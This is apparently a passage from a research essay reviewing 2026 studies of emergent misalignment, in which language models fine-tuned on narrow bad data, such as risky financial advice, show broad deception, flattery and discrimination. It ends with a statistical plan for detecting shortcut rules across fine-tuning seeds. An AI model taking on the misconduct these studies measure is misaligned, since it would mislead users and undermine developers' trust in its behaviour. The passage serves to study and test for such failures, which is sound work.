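Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an alternative solution that fits the narrow training data equally well without the broad misconduct. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using several step-size schedules. Some schedules repeatedly return to large steps, which might push the model towards a different minimum of the loss. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also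 behaved better. The largest difference in behaviour among these pairs was small, and it shrank as they added test questions, as it would if it were noise.

Zhang and colleagues found no strong alternative, as we would expect if general misconduct is much easier to learn than misconduct confined to finance. They caution that the runs may have reached the same minimum or different minima that all produce misconduct. These experiments varied schedules rather than seeds and used one model and one dataset, so a rarer, better-behaved outcome remains possible.

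### Scores that change with the test

Differences between runs are hard to interpret if the measurements are fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to stop the misconduct, and further bad advice did not bring it back. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misbehave again. They also tracked the direction in which the fine-tuned weights moved. A sharp turn that earlier work had linked to the onset of misconduct appeared in the first phase but not in the later ones, so it did not reliably track behaviour.

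A single misconduct score can also hide differences. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. If a rate rises from 10% to 28%, Δ is 0.18/0.90 = 0.2. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight-question test, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

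These pairs differed in their model or dataset, so the figure doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each of the 104 combinations, and they point out that their error bars omit variation between training runs. They also measured general ability, which fell by 6.7 percentage points in the model with the largest rise in misconduct, so some of that model's bad answers may have been mistakes.

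Even studies that use several seeds may not report the spread. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds by default and reports the mean, which could hide a split between seeds.

Schreiber and Goldstein, Zhang and colleagues, Rao and colleagues, and Domingues and colleagues all fine-tuned models on example answers. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning but studied the seed of the reward model. None of them measured how a language model's values vary when only the seed of its reinforcement learning changes. That variation could be larger because, as with the maze agents, a model's early behaviour affects its later training data.

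### A plan for ten fine-tuning runs

Suppose a shop wants to fine-tune a language model to decide refund requests. It should approve requests made within 30 days of purchase. In the training examples, customers who ask in time always quote the shop's refund policy, and late customers never do. A model could therefore get every training example right by approving any request that quotes the policy. The developer can afford ten runs:

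1. Before training, write 400 requests on which the two rules disagree. Half are in time but don't quote the policy, and half are late but do. Match their length and tone, and set aside 200 of them, split evenly between the two kinds. Write another 200 requests on which the rules agree.
2. Test the original model on all the requests except those set aside, and on separate tests of general ability and of several kinds of misconduct. This uses up none of the ten runs.
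3. Fine-tune six copies. Give each its own data order and its own starting values for any new weights, keep everything else the same, and save several versions of each.
4. Plot a separate point for each copy. Record how often it follows the date when the rules disagree, how often it is right when they agree, and how each kind of misconduct has changed.
5. If all six copies follow the date, train four more in the same way. If any copy follows the quotation, add training examples that separate the rules and use the other four runs to test the new data.

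The developer can measure competence on requests where the rules agree and preference on requests where they disagree. The developer should report the two kinds of disagreement separately, because a model that approves everything scores 100% on one kind and 0% on the other. With 200 requests, the standard error of a copy's overall score is at most 3.5 percentage points, so the developer can easily tell a copy that follows the date 95% of the time from one that follows it 30% of the time.

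Stopping after six runs is a compromise. If half of all seeds learn the wrong rule, six runs will almost certainly include at least one that does. If a fifth do, there is a 26% chance that none of the six runs will. One clear failure is enough to show that the training data permit the wrong rule. But four runs without a failure on the new data would be weak evidence that the problem is solved, because the wrong rule could still occur in up to 53% of seeds.

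Now suppose all ten runs use the original data, and nine follow the date while one follows the quotation. The 95% confidence interval for the share of seeds that fail is 0.3% to 45%. The developer should test the odd copy's other saved versions to see whether its behaviour is stable or was still changing when training stopped. The other nine can still be candidates for deployment. After choosing one, the developer should test it on the 200 unused requests, because the best score on the first set may be partly due to luck.

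If misconduct rises in every copy, the developer has reason not to deploy them but doesn't yet know the cause. To find out whether the refund examples are responsible, the developer would do better to split the ten runs into five pairs. Both copies in a pair would use the same seed and prompts, but one would train on the original answers and the other on answers known to be harmless.

Even after ten clean runs, the wrong rule could still occur in up to 26% of seeds. All ten copies share one pretrained model, so the runs don't test whether the same recipe would work on another. Splitting the runs between two pretrained models could reveal a large difference between them, but two is a very small sample of pretraining seeds. The copies may also share a third rule that the developer never thought of, such as approving requests that mention a receipt. The tests may also miss rare misbehaviour.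 If a copy gives a harmful answer to one request in 10,000, a test with 400 requests has only a 4% chance of catching it.
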